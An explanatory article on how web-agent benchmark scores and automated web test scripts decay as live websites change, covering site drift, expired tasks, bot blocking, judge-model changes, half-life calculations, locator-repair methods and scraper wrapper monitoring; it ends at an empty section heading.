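# How Web Agent Test Results Decay as Live Websites Change

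## What does a web agent's score depend on besides the agent?

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in a browser. Given an instruction in ordinary language, such as to compare two phones or book a hotel room, it reads pages, clicks, types and follows links. Developers compare agents by their success rate on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks. Several of the best-known benchmarks run on live public websites, whose owners can redesign pages, drop features, change prices or block automated visitors at any time. A success rate measured in January therefore depends on both the agent and the state of those websites in January. Site drift is any change to a live site after a test that could alter the result if the test were repeated.

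### How an agent works through a task

An agent works in a loop. Its software captures the current page and passes it to an AI model in one or more of three forms: a screenshot; the DOM, which is the tree of elements that a browser builds from the page's code; or the accessibility tree, a simplified text version that gives each element's role and label, such as a button labelled "Search". The model picks an action, the browser carries it out, and the software captures the page again. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), a benchmark of websites rebuilt in the styles of different eras, lets agents click, open an address, switch tabs or send a message to the user. A full record of every page would exceed the model's input limit, so these agents usually work from the latest page and their own earlier responses.

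A run ends when the agent declares the task done or reaches a step limit, which is 50 actions in *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026). The whole run then receives a single verdict of success or failure. *RMSWeb* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as a success only if the agent declares the task done and passes the benchmark's check, so an agent that reaches the right page but never declares the task done gets no credit.

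An agent consists of a model, the software around it (the harness), its instructions and the form in which it receives the page. Yuan and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro completed 75.9% of their tasks when it received both screenshot and DOM, and 59.2% with the DOM alone. In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna at the same effort setting in two harnesses, and it passed 22.08% of 77 everyday tasks in one and 12.99% in the other. To keep an agent unchanged, a tester has to freeze all four parts, which isn't always possible. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists `computer-use-preview`, a model for operating computers and browsers, as shut down on 23 July 2026, so nobody can rerun an agent built on it.

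### Snapshots, replicas and live sites

Testers have three kinds of place to run an agent, and the choice decides what can move.

A snapshot is a saved page with no working site behind it. The agent predicts the next action, and the tester compares it with what a person did when recording the task. Mind2Web, a collection of 2,350 tasks from 137 websites, works this way. The pages and the route through them stay fixed. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Illusion of Progress?* that the agent can only follow the recorded path, even where another path would have worked.

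A replica is a self-hosted copy or imitation of a site that changes only when its owner changes it. WebArena, the best-known example, has four such sites and 812 tasks. The agent can explore, make mistakes and recover while the layout, data and access rules stay the same. A program can often check the outcome, which keeps the grading consistent too. Yuan and colleagues object that replicas lack the pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays of real sites, and so inflate agents' scores. *WebForge* adds these features to the sites it generates.

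A live benchmark runs on real websites, so the tester controls very little besides the wording of the tasks and the rules of the test. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 public websites, and Online-Mind2Web, which Xue and colleagues built, has 300 tasks on 136. The rules also affect the score. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple program that typed a query into Google and opened one result, and it solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks. For their own tests, they gave each agent a starting address and told it not to use Google Search.

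An agent's score on a snapshot or replica can stay the same for ten years while the real site changes, so it becomes a worse guide to how the agent would do there. On a live benchmark, changes to the site affect the score itself, and their effect is mixed with that of everything else that changed. Ishmam and Marino built their replicas because real websites change slowly and unpredictably, and no experimenter can change the design of a live shop while holding its stock constant.

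### One hotel booking over a year

Suppose that in January 2026 a tester writes this task for a travel site: find the cheapest hotel in Lisbon with free cancellation for two adults from 14 to 16 May, and go as far as the payment page. The agent succeeds, and the tester then repeats the task every few weeks without changing the agent.

In March the site swaps its two date boxes for a pop-up calendar and tucks the free-cancellation filter behind an icon. A person loses a few seconds, but the agent looks for a box to type in, doesn't find one and stops. This is interface change, meaning site drift in layout, page code or workflow that leaves the task possible. The same redesign could lower one agent's score and raise another's. Ishmam and Marino note that the oldest page designs are often harder to navigate by eye but easier for agents that read text, because the underlying code is simpler.

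Our tester's booking task expires in mid-May, when its dates pass and the room can no longer be booked. A task also expires when a site removes a feature that the task needs, a problem that *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) raises about live benchmarks in general. Expiry is common enough that Xue and colleagues found 47% of 650 sampled Mind2Web tasks either invalid or paired with an outdated recorded path. The usual repair is to move the dates forward, as Liu and colleagues did for hotel and flight tasks and as our tester does by changing May to November. Strictly speaking, this creates a new task with different prices and rooms, but it allows the series of tests to continue.

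In September the site installs stronger bot protection. A person with a normal browser still gets in, but the agent gets a refusal page. This kind of site drift, a change in who may use the site, is called access change. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured how often such refusals occur. In October 2026 they requested pages from 4,705 popular sites, first as the Chrome browser and again moments later with only the software's announced name changed. 21% of the sites served Chrome but refused ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's assistant uses when it fetches a page for someone. Travel sites were the strictest category, with 36.9% of 83 sites refusing fetchers that identified themselves as AI.

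Chen and colleagues obtained those figures by imitating the AI companies' software. When they asked Anthropic's real fetcher, which sends requests from an address that sites can verify, to get pages that had refused the imitation, it received 77% of them. They also fetched only single pages, so the figures don't measure how often bookings would fail. Still, the tester's setup clearly affects the result. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, visited 10,000 websites with four browser configurations and found blocking rates from 7% to 15%, depending on the configuration. Liu and colleagues had to run 43 Cambridge Dictionary tasks separately because the custom browser name they used elsewhere triggered that site's defences.

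A web agent's score also depends on the judge, the person or model that decides whether a run succeeded. On live sites the judge is usually a model, because people are slow and fixed rules break when pages change. Suppose the site lets the agent back in, and the agent, though unchanged, happens to handle the calendar. In late October it reaches the payment page, but the tester still records a failure because the judge has changed. The old judge accepted the ticked filter, while the new one requires the words "free cancellation" to appear in a screenshot.

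Changing the judge can change the score substantially. Xue and colleagues scored the same runs of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, in three ways. Human reviewers put its success rate at 61.3%, a judge built on GPT-4o at 71.8%, and the same judging method built on o4-mini at 58.3%. Switching from GPT-4o to o4-mini therefore lowered the score by 13.5 points. Chance variation in the judging is unlikely to explain the gap, since repeating the GPT-4o judgements three times gave an average standard deviation of 1.1 points.

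Testers can't always avoid replacing the judge model. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini to shut down on 23 October 2026 and will withdraw the last GPT-4o versions on 14 January 2027. Switching to another strong model doesn't restore the old standard. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that on average only 16.1% of their errors overlapped on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. The comparison didn't include web tasks, but the same problem probably affects them. Keeping the same judge doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) shows that an unchanged judge can make different errors on different coding and customer-service agents.

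### A stale benchmark or a less reliable agent?

A live score can fall because tasks have expired or because the agent has become less reliable. These problems need different fixes, though people tend to talk about them as if they were the same. If tasks have expired, they should be replaced, and the agent may be as useful as ever. If the agent now fails at bookings that a person can still make, its users have a problem that editing the task list will not fix. This can happen even when the agent has not changed, because its reliability also depends on the site.

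A simple identity separates the two, if we ignore judge error:

score = share of tasks still possible × success on possible tasks

If 90% of the tasks are still possible and the agent succeeds on 80% of those, the score is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. If the agent scored 0.80 a year earlier, when every task was possible, the whole drop comes from expired tasks. But the two scores would be the same if no tasks had expired and the agent had slipped from 0.80 to 0.72. To distinguish these cases, somebody has to check which tasks are still possible.

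A task counts as possible here if a person with an ordinary browser could complete it. Interface changes therefore affect the second factor, the share of possible tasks that the agent completes. Access changes also affect this share, but a blocked agent has not become less capable, so it helps to record blocks separately from other failures. A change of judge affects neither factor, only how their product is measured.

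After moving dates forward in the WebVoyager tasks, Liu and colleagues removed 55 of the 643 as outdated or unverifiable and kept 588. Their smaller model succeeded on 86.39% of the tasks they kept, but its score would drop to about 79% (588/643 × 86.39%) if the removed tasks counted as failures. Some of those tasks may still be possible, even if nobody can verify the results. Teams also disagree about which tasks to keep. Liu and colleagues report that the developers of another agent, Fara-7B, kept 595.

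A web agent's score also depends on when its output is judged. Huang and colleagues saved a full set of finished runs and scored the same outputs again later, using a judge that checks each claim against the live page the agent cited. The mean score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and to 61.42% after 30, because prices, review counts and availability had changed and the pages no longer supported answers that had been correct. When the researchers instead ran three agents afresh, 30 days apart, and judged each run promptly, they found no systematic decline, though a month is too short and three agents too few to rule out a slow one. The loss of about seven and a half points came from saved answers going out of date, but a tester who judged a backlog of runs a month late could easily mistake it for a decline in the agent's performance.

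### Hazard rates and half-lives

Studies of decay follow different things (tasks, scripts, page addresses) for different lengths of time, and "20% failed" means little without the period. The hazard rate puts them on one scale. It is the rate at which surviving items fail per unit of time. If that rate is a constant h, the share that survives to time t is e^(−ht). Write f for the share that has failed by then, so that 1 − f = e^(−ht), and solve for h:

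h = −ln(1 − f) / t

The half-life, the time in which half of the items fail, follows by setting f to one half:

half-life = ln 2 / h

If 20 of 100 items fail in a year, then h = −ln(0.80) / 1 = 0.223 per year, and the half-life is 0.693 / 0.223 = 3.1 years. The rate is slightly above 0.20 because the pool shrinks as items fail. At the same rate, a fifth of the remaining 80 items fail in the second year, which leaves 64. A study in which 10% of items failed in six months would give h = 0.21 per year, which is nearly the same rate even though the reported failure percentage is half as large.

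The formula assumes that failures occur evenly over time, but on the web they mostly don't. Suppose that all 20 failures in the example were tasks on one travel site that launched a new design in November. A study that ended in October would have found no decay, while one that covered only November would have found a hazard rate of 2.7 per year and a half-life of about three months. The half-life of 3.1 years is a fair average of the two periods but doesn't describe either one. Hotel and flight tasks also fail unevenly, on dates that can be predicted from the tasks themselves. Some tasks break more easily than others, and these fail first, so a rate from the first few months will often overestimate how quickly the remaining tasks will fail. The formula also treats every failure as permanent, but some reverse, as when a site lifts a block.

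Scores jump most where many tasks share a site or a supplier. The 43 Cambridge Dictionary tasks make up 7.3% of the WebVoyager tasks that Liu and colleagues kept, so if that one site blocked the agent, a perfect score could fall by seven points overnight. A supplier's decision can affect many sites at once. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes how Cloudflare, which routes more than 16% of global internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. Crawlers collect pages in bulk and are not browsing agents, but a similar default for agents would affect thousands of sites in the same week, and nobody could predict that from a half-life calculated the month before.

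## How often do automated web tests break when a site changes, and which last longest?

Software testers dealt with changing websites long before web agents existed. They write scripts that click through a site as a customer would, rerun them after each release, and repair the ones that break. In a study of 120 popular live sites, 82% of the working scripts broke within about six months.

### How a script loses a button

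Many of these scripts use Selenium, a tool that lets a program open pages in a browser, find elements and act on them. The following lines search a hotel site and apply a filter:

```python
driver.get(HOTEL_SITE)
driver.find_element(By.ID, "city").send_keys("Lisbon")
driver.find_element(By.CSS_SELECTOR, ".search-btn").click()
driver.find_element(By.XPATH, "/html/body/div[2]/ul/li[3]/a").click()
```

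Each `find_element` call contains a locator, an expression that a script uses to find one element on a page. The locator for the city box is an ID, a name that should belong to only one element. The locator for the search button is a CSS selector, which here matches any element of the class `search-btn`. A class is a label that developers attach to elements, mostly to style them. The last line uses an absolute XPath, a route through the DOM from the top of the page. This one goes to the second block in the body, the list inside it, the third item, and then the link. Suppose this link is the "Free cancellation" filter.

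Suppose a developer then renames the class to `btn-primary` while tidying the style sheet. The button looks and works as before, but Selenium finds no element with the old class, so it raises an error and the script stops.

Moving a menu item can do more harm. If the site adds a "Breakfast included" filter at the top of the list, "Free cancellation" moves from third to fourth. The XPath still leads to the third link, so the script applies the wrong filter and continues. The mistake may not show up until several steps later, if it shows up at all.

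Real sites change in the same way. *Similarity-based web element localization for robust test automation* (Nass, Alégroth and colleagues, 2022) compares versions of YouTube's home page from 2019 and 2020 and shows that the History link moved from third to fifth place in the menu. *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications* (Kluge and Stocco, 2025) gives an example from Zoom, where a selector pointed to a phone number in September 2022 but to the Support button four months later.

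Testers call it breakage when a script or locator fails after a site change although the site still works. Brisset, Rouvoy and colleagues (2021), in *Erratum*, distinguish breakage from a test failure, in which the script exposes a real fault in the site, such as a search function that is down.

### What developers' repair records show

One way to estimate how often tests break is to look at how often developers edit them. *Prevalence and Maintenance of Automated Functional Tests for Web Applications* (Christophe, Stevens and colleagues, 2014) examined the histories of eight open-source web applications with at least 40 Selenium files each. It counted how many commits (saved sets of changes) in a row left every Selenium file untouched. Half of these gaps were four commits or shorter, and three quarters were nine or shorter. Three quarters of the gaps lasted about two days or less.

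The 75% in this result is a share of gaps, and a gap ended whenever a developer changed any Selenium file for any reason, including to add a new test. *ReproBreak* (Santos de Moura, Adamietz and colleagues, 2026) overstates the result by citing it as evidence that locators caused up to 75% of Selenium test files to change every nine commits. The figure doesn't measure the share of files that changed, or separate changes caused by locators from other changes.

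Christophe and colleagues also measured how long each test file lasted before developers deleted it or rewrote more than about a third of it in one commit. The median was 86 days, but that excludes the roughly 80% of files still in use when the researchers collected their data, so the half-life of all the files must be a good deal longer. Projects differed widely in how often they changed their Selenium files. One did so after every five other commits on average, and another after every 75. The developers of the second project later deleted all their Selenium tests as obsolete.

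Hammoudi (2016), in *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*, tested eight web applications using a tool that records a person's clicks and typing as a script. Hammoudi recorded tests on an early version of each application, ran them on the next version, repaired whatever broke and repeated the process with later versions. There were 1,065 breakages across 453 versions. Santos de Moura and colleagues put the share due to fragile locators at 73.6%. Other breakages came from options removed from drop-down lists, sessions that expired sooner and new pop-up boxes. The study is more useful for understanding why tests break than how quickly they break, because Hammoudi counted by version and not by month.

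Developers sometimes edit locators that still work, so an edited locator doesn't prove that a test broke. To tell the two cases apart, Santos de Moura and colleagues take a commit in which a developer changed a locator and run the test with the new locator on the new version of the application. If it passes, they restore the old locator, change nothing else, and run the test again. A failure now must come from the old locator, so they count the change as a break. If the test passes again, the edit was only precautionary.

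They searched 359 open-source projects that use Cypress or Playwright, two other browser-testing tools, and found 9,572 locator changes. The swap-back test needs a working copy of the application at each commit, which they could build for four of the ten projects with the most changes. Of the 580 changes they validated in those four, 449 (77%) were real breaks. One project, a data-table component, accounted for 258 of the breaks, and nearly all of its changes were breaks. In the other three projects, 62% of the changes were breaks. Between a fifth and two fifths of these locator edits therefore repaired nothing, so a study that counts edits will overstate breakage.

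### 120 live sites, six months apart

In these open-source projects, the people who change the application can also update its tests, but a web agent usually works on somebody else's site. In *Who's to Blame?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested scripts on such sites in 2024 and 2025.

The researchers started from Mind2Web, a set of tasks recorded in mid-2023 as people clicked, typed and chose from menus on real websites. A program turned the recordings into 2,052 Selenium scripts. For each element, it used the first available locator from a ranked list of ten types, with IDs at the top and absolute position at the bottom. Repairing every script by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers kept only the longest one for each site. They also dropped 17 of the 137 sites that had shut down or kept blocking automated visitors. That left 120 scripts, one per site, for tasks such as valuing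 a used car or booking a trip in several stages.

In late 2024, all 120 scripts failed. Zhang and colleagues ran each script until it stopped, used the error message and a screenshot to find the cause, fixed it, and repeated this until the script had passed at least twice. About six months later, in early 2025, they reran the repaired scripts unchanged, and 98 of the 120 (81.7%) had broken again. The table gives the main causes they recorded. The first-round counts can include several causes per script, but the rerun counts include only one for each failed script.

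| Cause | Scripts affected, late 2024 (of 120) | Failures in the rerun (of 98) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or ambiguous locator | 99 | 24 |
| Incidental change to the page or its code | 69 | 50 |
| Inputs out of date, such as past dates | 42 | 5 |
| Changed workflow | 30 | 12 |
| Selenium judged an element ready too early | 26 | 1 |
| Script didn't wait for the rest of the page | 24 | 2 |
| Pop-up from the site itself | 8 | 1 |

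The other three failures in the rerun came from deeply nested elements, duplicate elements and third-party content.

The first round is a poor measure of decay. Nobody had run these scripts in 2023, so some of them may never have worked. Selenium sometimes failed to scroll an element into view, as on the American Kennel Club's site, and it would probably have failed the same way a year earlier. The rerun is a much better measure because every script in it had recently passed at least twice.

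Half of the failures in the rerun came from incidental changes, which were small alterations to the page and often side effects of unrelated work. Some broke even the locators that testers trust most, because developers had removed IDs or changed `data-testid`, an attribute that exists so that tests can find an element.

Zhang and colleagues then asked OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since overtaken, to repair the 98 broken scripts. For each one, it received the script, the error message, the failing line, a screenshot with the page's elements marked and a list of those elements, and it could suggest up to five fixes. The researchers report that it repaired 81 of the 98 (82.7%), although their figures for the separate causes add up to 80. It fixed 46 of the 50 failures caused by incidental changes and 10 of the 12 caused by changed workflows.

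That is a good result for a model that never saw the old version of the site. But the researchers counted a repair as successful if any of the five suggestions got the script past the step where it had stopped, even if the script then failed at a later step.

### The half-life of a script and of a step

The share of scripts that survived, 22 out of 120, is 0.183. If scripts break at a constant rate over six months, the hazard rate and half-life are:

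h = −ln(0.183) / 6 = 0.283 per month

half-life = 0.693 / 0.283 = 2.45 months

At that rate, fewer than one script in 120 would survive the year and a half between the Mind2Web recordings and the first round of tests. None did, which is consistent with that rate, but this is weak evidence because some of the scripts never worked.

The researchers checked the scripts only once, so we can't test the assumption that the rate is constant. The length of the interval is also approximate. If it was five months, the half-life would fall to 2.0 months.

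A half-life of 2.45 months is short even for test scripts. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that put the typical half-life of test cases at 5 to 12 months. Part of the difference is probably because they chose the longest script on each site, which has the most places to break.

The effect of length is easy to work out. Suppose that a script has n steps, that each step survives six months with probability s, and that steps break independently. The whole script survives only if every step does, so its chance of survival is sⁿ. The average Mind2Web task has 7.3 steps, which gives:

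s = 0.183^(1/7.3) = 0.79

So a step can have a 79% chance of lasting six months while the whole script has only an 18% chance. If steps break independently and at constant rates, the script's hazard rate is the sum of its steps' hazard rates. A step's half-life would then be 7.3 times the script's, or about 18 months.

Both assumptions behind the 79% are doubtful. The scripts in the study were the longest for their sites, so they probably had more than 7.3 steps. With 15 steps, the same result would imply that 89% of steps survive. Steps also don't break independently, since one redesign can break every locator on a page at once. When breakages cluster like this, more scripts survive intact than the formula predicts, so the calculation overstates the survival rate per step. The two errors have opposite effects, and the published figures don't show which is larger.

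### Locators that last longer

If small losses compound, making each locator modestly more durable should make a script last much longer. Researchers have tried several ways to do this.

The simplest is to make the locator depend on less of the page. Robula+, an algorithm by Maurizio Leotta and colleagues, builds an XPath step by step. It starts with a general expression that matches far too much and adds one detail at a time until only the target is left. For the search button on the hotel site, the steps might be:

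- `//*` matches every element on the page.
- `//button` matches every button.
- `//button[@name='search']` matches only the search button.

Kluge and Stocco describe how later versions of the algorithm rank attributes by how stable they tend to be and leave out the fragile ones. The finished locator contains nothing about the blocks around the button, so it keeps working if the site moves the button, but it breaks if the button's name changes.

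A multi-locator, also from Leotta's group, spreads this risk across several locators for the same element, each built in a different way. Each locator votes for the element it finds on the new page, and the votes can be weighted by how well each type of locator survived past changes. In a test on six websites, summarised by Nass and colleagues, this method cut the share of failed searches from 12% to 8%. The weakness of voting is that a locator gets a vote only if it identifies exactly one element, so a near miss is ignored.

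Nass and colleagues designed Similo to make use of near misses. It stores 14 properties of the target element from the old page, such as its tag (the type of element), ID, visible text, position and neighbouring text. On the new page it compares every visible element with this record and calculates a score:

score = Σ (weight of property × similarity of property)

Each similarity lies between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). Five properties that the researchers expected to be stable, including the ID and the visible text, have a weight of 1.5, and the other nine have a weight of 0.5. The method chooses the element with the highest score, even if none of its properties matches exactly.

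One of Similo's mistakes shows how the scoring works. AliExpress had a menu link called "Home & Garden", which it later shortened to "Home". The new menu also had a link called "Home Improvement". Nass and colleagues give this simplified comparison, with four properties of equal weight:

| Property | "Home" (correct) | "Home Improvement" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Visible text | 0.30 | 0.43 |
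| Absolute XPath | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| XPath from nearest ID | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Total | 3.12 | 3.21 |

The correct link was slightly closer in position, but the wrong link scored 0.09 points higher because the method compares text by counting how many characters have to change. By that measure, "Home & Garden" is more similar to "Home Improvement" than to "Home".

Nass and colleagues compared the methods on 598 elements that appeared in both old and new copies of 40 popular home pages from the Internet Archive. The copies were 12 to 60 months apart, with an average of about 34. The half-lives in this table are rough conversions based on that average gap and a constant breakage rate.

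| Method | Elements it failed to find | Rough half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute XPath | 79% | 1.3 years |
| XPath from nearest ID | 59% | 2.2 years |
| Selenium IDE's own choice | 47% | 3.1 years |
| Robula+ | 35% | 4.5 years |
| Multi-locator, theoretical limit | 24% | 7.0 years |
| Similo | 12% | 15 years |

The multi-locator figure is a best case because it counts a success whenever any of the five stored locators was right, even if the vote would have gone against it. Similo still failed half as often as the multi-locator. Similo's half-life of 15 years is far longer than the five years the data cover, so it is useful only for comparison.

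Another drawback of Similo is that it always returns an element unless the tester sets a minimum score, even if the target has gone or hasn't loaded yet. The script may then click the wrong link and continue, whereas it would stop if an absolute XPath found nothing. Similo's failure rate doesn't capture this difference. The minimum score is hard to set because a high one rejects correct matches and a low one lets wrong ones through.

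### What the 2025 comparison changed

Similo's inventors later proposed a successor, VON Similo. A button that looks like one element to the user is often several nested elements in the DOM, such as a link containing an icon and a label. VON Similo combines the properties of elements that overlap on the screen, so a match on any of them counts. *Robust web element identification for evolving applications by considering visual overlaps* (Nass, Alégroth and colleagues, 2023) reports 94.7% accuracy for VON Similo and 83.8% for Similo.

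Kluge and Stocco reran both methods and found that this advantage came largely from how the 2023 study measured accuracy. In that study, each method only had to decide whether two given elements matched. A real script has to pick one element out of perhaps 800 on a page. If a method correctly rejects 97% of wrong elements, its chance of rejecting all 799 wrong ones is practically zero. When the two methods had to find the exact element on the original Similo test set, Similo succeeded in 86.6% of cases and VON Similo in 77.5%.

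A third version used GPT-4 to choose among the ten best candidates. Kluge and Stocco could not replicate it because its developers hadn't specified the model's version or settings. Its originally reported accuracy was 95.0%, counting any element that overlapped the target as correct. A combination of Similo and VON Similo with tuned weights reached 95.5% by the same standard, without a language model.

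Kluge and Stocco also objected to the long gaps between versions. Testers run their scripts every night or every week, so three years of changes rarely build up between runs. They therefore collected 16 versions of 30 home pages, four months apart, and matched the elements by hand, which gave 10,376 pairs of old and new elements. In 26% of the pairs, the absolute XPath had stopped working but another basic locator still worked. In another 19%, the ID, the absolute XPath and the XPath from the nearest ID had all failed. Similo found 95.8% of the elements in this hardest group, and a version with tuned weights found 98.8%. The tuned result may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the weights using the same collection of pages.

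These figures also show that assuming a constant failure rate can be very misleading. Absolute XPaths failed in 45% of the pairs after four months, which implies a half-life of 4.6 months. The data from Nass and colleagues, with gaps of several years, gave 15 months for the same type of locator. Different sites and matching rules may explain part of the difference, but uneven change would also produce it, because fragile locators fail first and a short study therefore gives a shorter half-life than a long one. On LinkedIn, all the basic locators failed in 42% of the pairs, compared with fewer than 1% on the US Postal Service's site.

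Similo found the exact element in 99.0% of all the pairs. If steps were independent, a ten-step script would have a 90% chance of still working after four months (0.99¹⁰). A ten-step script that could use only the three basic locators would have a 12% chance (0.81¹⁰), even if it picked a working locator whenever there was one. Similo can also update its stored properties after each successful match, so if it runs regularly, it has smaller changes to handle each time.

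But no locator can find an element that the site has removed, and only 547 of the 933 elements that Kluge and Stocco tracked were present in all 16 versions. Both comparisons used home pages, which consist mostly of links, headings and menus. The methods may do worse on a booking form, which has more drop-down lists and fields that appear only after a click.

Erratum, a program by Brisset and colleagues, matches the whole DOM of the old page to the whole DOM of the new one. It first pairs the elements that are easy to recognise and then uses them to place their neighbours, so it can find a link that has lost its ID by finding the menu that contains it. The researchers report that Erratum was 67% more accurate than WATER, an older repair tool that compares elements one by one, on more than 83,000 locators covering real and artificial page changes. Operators of web scrapers face the same repair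 problem with their extraction rules.

### How far the comparison with web agents holds

A web agent that reads each page afresh has no stored locator to break. If the class of the search button changes, the agent can still see a button labelled "Search". An agent that reuses selectors saved from earlier runs loses this advantage. Agents can also backtrack after a mistake and try another route, so their errors don't have to compound as strictly as a script's. For both reasons, the half-life of 2.45 months is not a forecast for agents.

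In the rerun by Zhang and colleagues, incidental page changes and weak locators caused 74 of the 98 failures. As a rough adjustment, if an agent were immune to all of these but failed wherever a script failed for another reason, it would lose 24 of the 120 tasks (20%) in six months. That corresponds to a half-life of about 19 months.

That estimate could be wrong in either direction. Changed workflows account for half of the 24 failures, and an agent that plans as it goes can often figure out a new workflow. But a script stops at its first failure, so a broken locator may have hidden a changed workflow or a pop-up later in the same task. A new layout can also confuse an agent without breaking any locators.

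Both scripts and agents can fail because of timing. Zhang and colleagues describe a form on the travel site Agoda that asks for the ages of two children. When the script opened the second list of ages, the first was still disappearing. The script found "7 years old" in the first list, but the option was gone by the time it clicked. An agent also chooses an element from a page it captured a moment earlier, and because a large model can take several seconds to respond, the page has more time to change.

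The repairs by o3 suggest similar weak spots. Like a web agent, o3 received a screenshot and a list of elements, and it handled most of the incidental changes. But it fixed none of the seven failures caused by timing, a pop-up, nested or duplicate elements, or third-party content. Seven cases are too few to estimate a rate. Also, o3 had to write code where an agent would act directly, so an agent might close a pop-up that o3 couldn't handle in code.

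Blocked access affects both scripts and agents, but it accounts for almost none of the 81.7% figure. Some of the 17 sites that Zhang and colleagues dropped at the start demanded a CAPTCHA or a second login step, despite a browser driver designed to avoid detection. If a web agent test kept such sites, the blocks would count as failures from the first day.

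## How do scraper operators measure and detect site changes?

A scraper is a program that collects data from websites, such as room prices for a comparison service. For each site it needs a wrapper, a set of rules for extracting data fields from that site's pages. A wrapper for a hotel site might take the hotel's name from each result's heading and the price from the second cell of the row below. Most wrappers find fields by their position in the page, as many test scripts do, so a redesign can break them.

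*Optimal Schemes for Robust Web Extraction* (Parameswaran, Dalvi and colleagues, 2011) describes a large extraction system at Yahoo in which ordinary wrappers, the programs that extract data from web pages, lasted two months on average, and 2% of them broke every day. That rate gives a half-life of about five weeks, less than half that of the test scripts that Zhang, Yao and colleagues reran.

An operator soon notices when a wrapper returns nothing. The worst failure is silent, when the wrapper keeps returning data but takes it from the wrong field. Suppose the hotel site adds a city tax column before the price. The second cell now holds the tax, so the comparison service lists every room in Lisbon at €4 a night and logs no errors. A web agent can make the same mistake, and a judge that checks only for a plausible number would pass it.

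### Comparing new output with old

*Regression Testing for Wrapper Maintenance* (Kushmerick, 1999) presents RAPTURE, a program that checks whether a wrapper's new output is the same kind of data as its old output. It compares general features of each field, such as the number of words and the share of digits. Standard regression testing saves the output of a working wrapper, reruns the wrapper later and checks that the two outputs match exactly. Because hotel prices change every day, this would raise an alarm at almost every visit to a hotel site. On 27 real sites, RAPTURE did substantially better than standard regression testing.

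Lerman, Minton and Knoblock (2003), in *Wrapper Maintenance*, added patterns to these features. Their program works as follows:

1. It runs a fixed set of queries while the wrapper works correctly and saves the output.
2. It splits each value into pieces and labels them by type. "4676 Admiralty Way" becomes a number followed by two capitalised words.
3. It keeps the opening sequences that occur more often than chance would produce. For American phone numbers, it learned a bracket, three digits, a bracket, three digits, a hyphen and a large number.
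4. It records averages, such as the number of results per page, the length of the values and the share of punctuation.
5. Every week or so it repeats the queries and tests whether the new output still fits.

The test in the last step adds up one term for each feature:

q = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Suppose 90 of 100 saved prices began with a dollar sign and a number. Among 20 new values, 18 should do the same. If only two do, this feature alone adds (2 − 18)² / 18 = 14.2 to the total. The program raises an alarm when the total for any field is so large that it would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, or when none of the learned patterns match.

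Lerman and colleagues monitored 27 wrappers on 23 sites, including Amazon and Yahoo, from May 1999 to March 2000. They checked all 438 comparisons by hand and found 37 changes, seven of which came from edits to the wrappers. Their detection program caught 35 of the 37 and raised 13 false alarms.

That is a good record, but the program raised false alarms in 13 of the 401 comparisons where nothing had changed, or 3.2%. At that rate, an operator who checked 1,000 wrappers a week would get about 30 false alarms. Many of the 13 came from ordinary variation in the data. Most stock prices had fallen on the day the program learned what stock quotes look like, and most had risen on the day of the test, so the column of price changes no longer matched the pattern it had learned. Another alarm went off because the CIA's *World Factbook* had replaced "km2" with "sq km".

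Raising fewer alarms means missing more changes. In the last 278 comparisons, the program caught only 55% of the changes when it used the averages alone, though 92% of its alarms were correct. With the patterns added, it caught every change, but only 71% of its alarms were correct. Even then, it is likely to miss a swap between two fields that look alike, such as a room's price with and without breakfast.

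The study's data also allow a rough estimate of how often sites change. If all 27 wrappers ran for the full ten months, they were in use for a combined total of more than 22 years, and the 30 changes made by the sites imply a half-life of about six months. However, the 438 comparisons, spaced 7 to 10 days apart, cover only 8 to 12 years of wrapper use, which implies a half-life of two to three months.

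The learned patterns can also help with repairs. After an alarm, the program searches the new pages for text that begins and ends like the old data, giving priority to text that appears in the same position on every page. It then learns new extraction rules from these examples. When Lerman and colleagues tried this on ten sites, the rebuilt wrappers found 80% of the correct values, and 90% of what they extracted was right. The method assumes that the data still has its old format, so it could fail if a site changes its layout and price format at the same time.

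### Pages that load without their content

Some silent failures happen before the wrapper extracts anything. A web server answers each request with a status code, and 200 means success. Shuyang Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested 7,293 pages in October 2026 with a program that downloads a page's code without running its scripts. About 60% of the requests returned 200, but an AI labeller judged that 20.9% of those pages lacked their main content. Some were empty frames that scripts would have filled in, and others were bot checks, consent notices or error pages. The labeller was somewhat too strict. When a second model reviewed part of the data, the estimate for that part fell from 25.5% to 20.0%.

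These pages can badly distort a measurement of site drift. Shuyang Zhang also measured how many web pages cited in expert-checked, AI-written answers still loaded but had changed so much that they no longer supported the answer. Counting every 200 response as real content gave a rate of 21.9%. Removing responses without usable content lowered it to 5.8%, so nearly three quarters of the apparent drift came from failed downloads.

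Simple checks catch most of these failures. A program can look for unusually little text, check whether it was redirected to the home page, and request a made-up address on the same site to see whether the response is similar. Together these checks found 86% of the unusable responses, with false alarms on about 5% of good ones. The detection rate falls to 79% if we leave out the made-up addresses that were part of the test. A text classifier found five to seven percentage points more but raised more than twice as many false alarms.

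Most web agents use a full browser, which fills in many of the empty frames by running the page's scripts. But the browser failed to get the content on 6.5% of the pages where the simple program got it, sometimes because the site blocked the browser or a consent notice covered the page.

### Ranking rules by their chance of surviving

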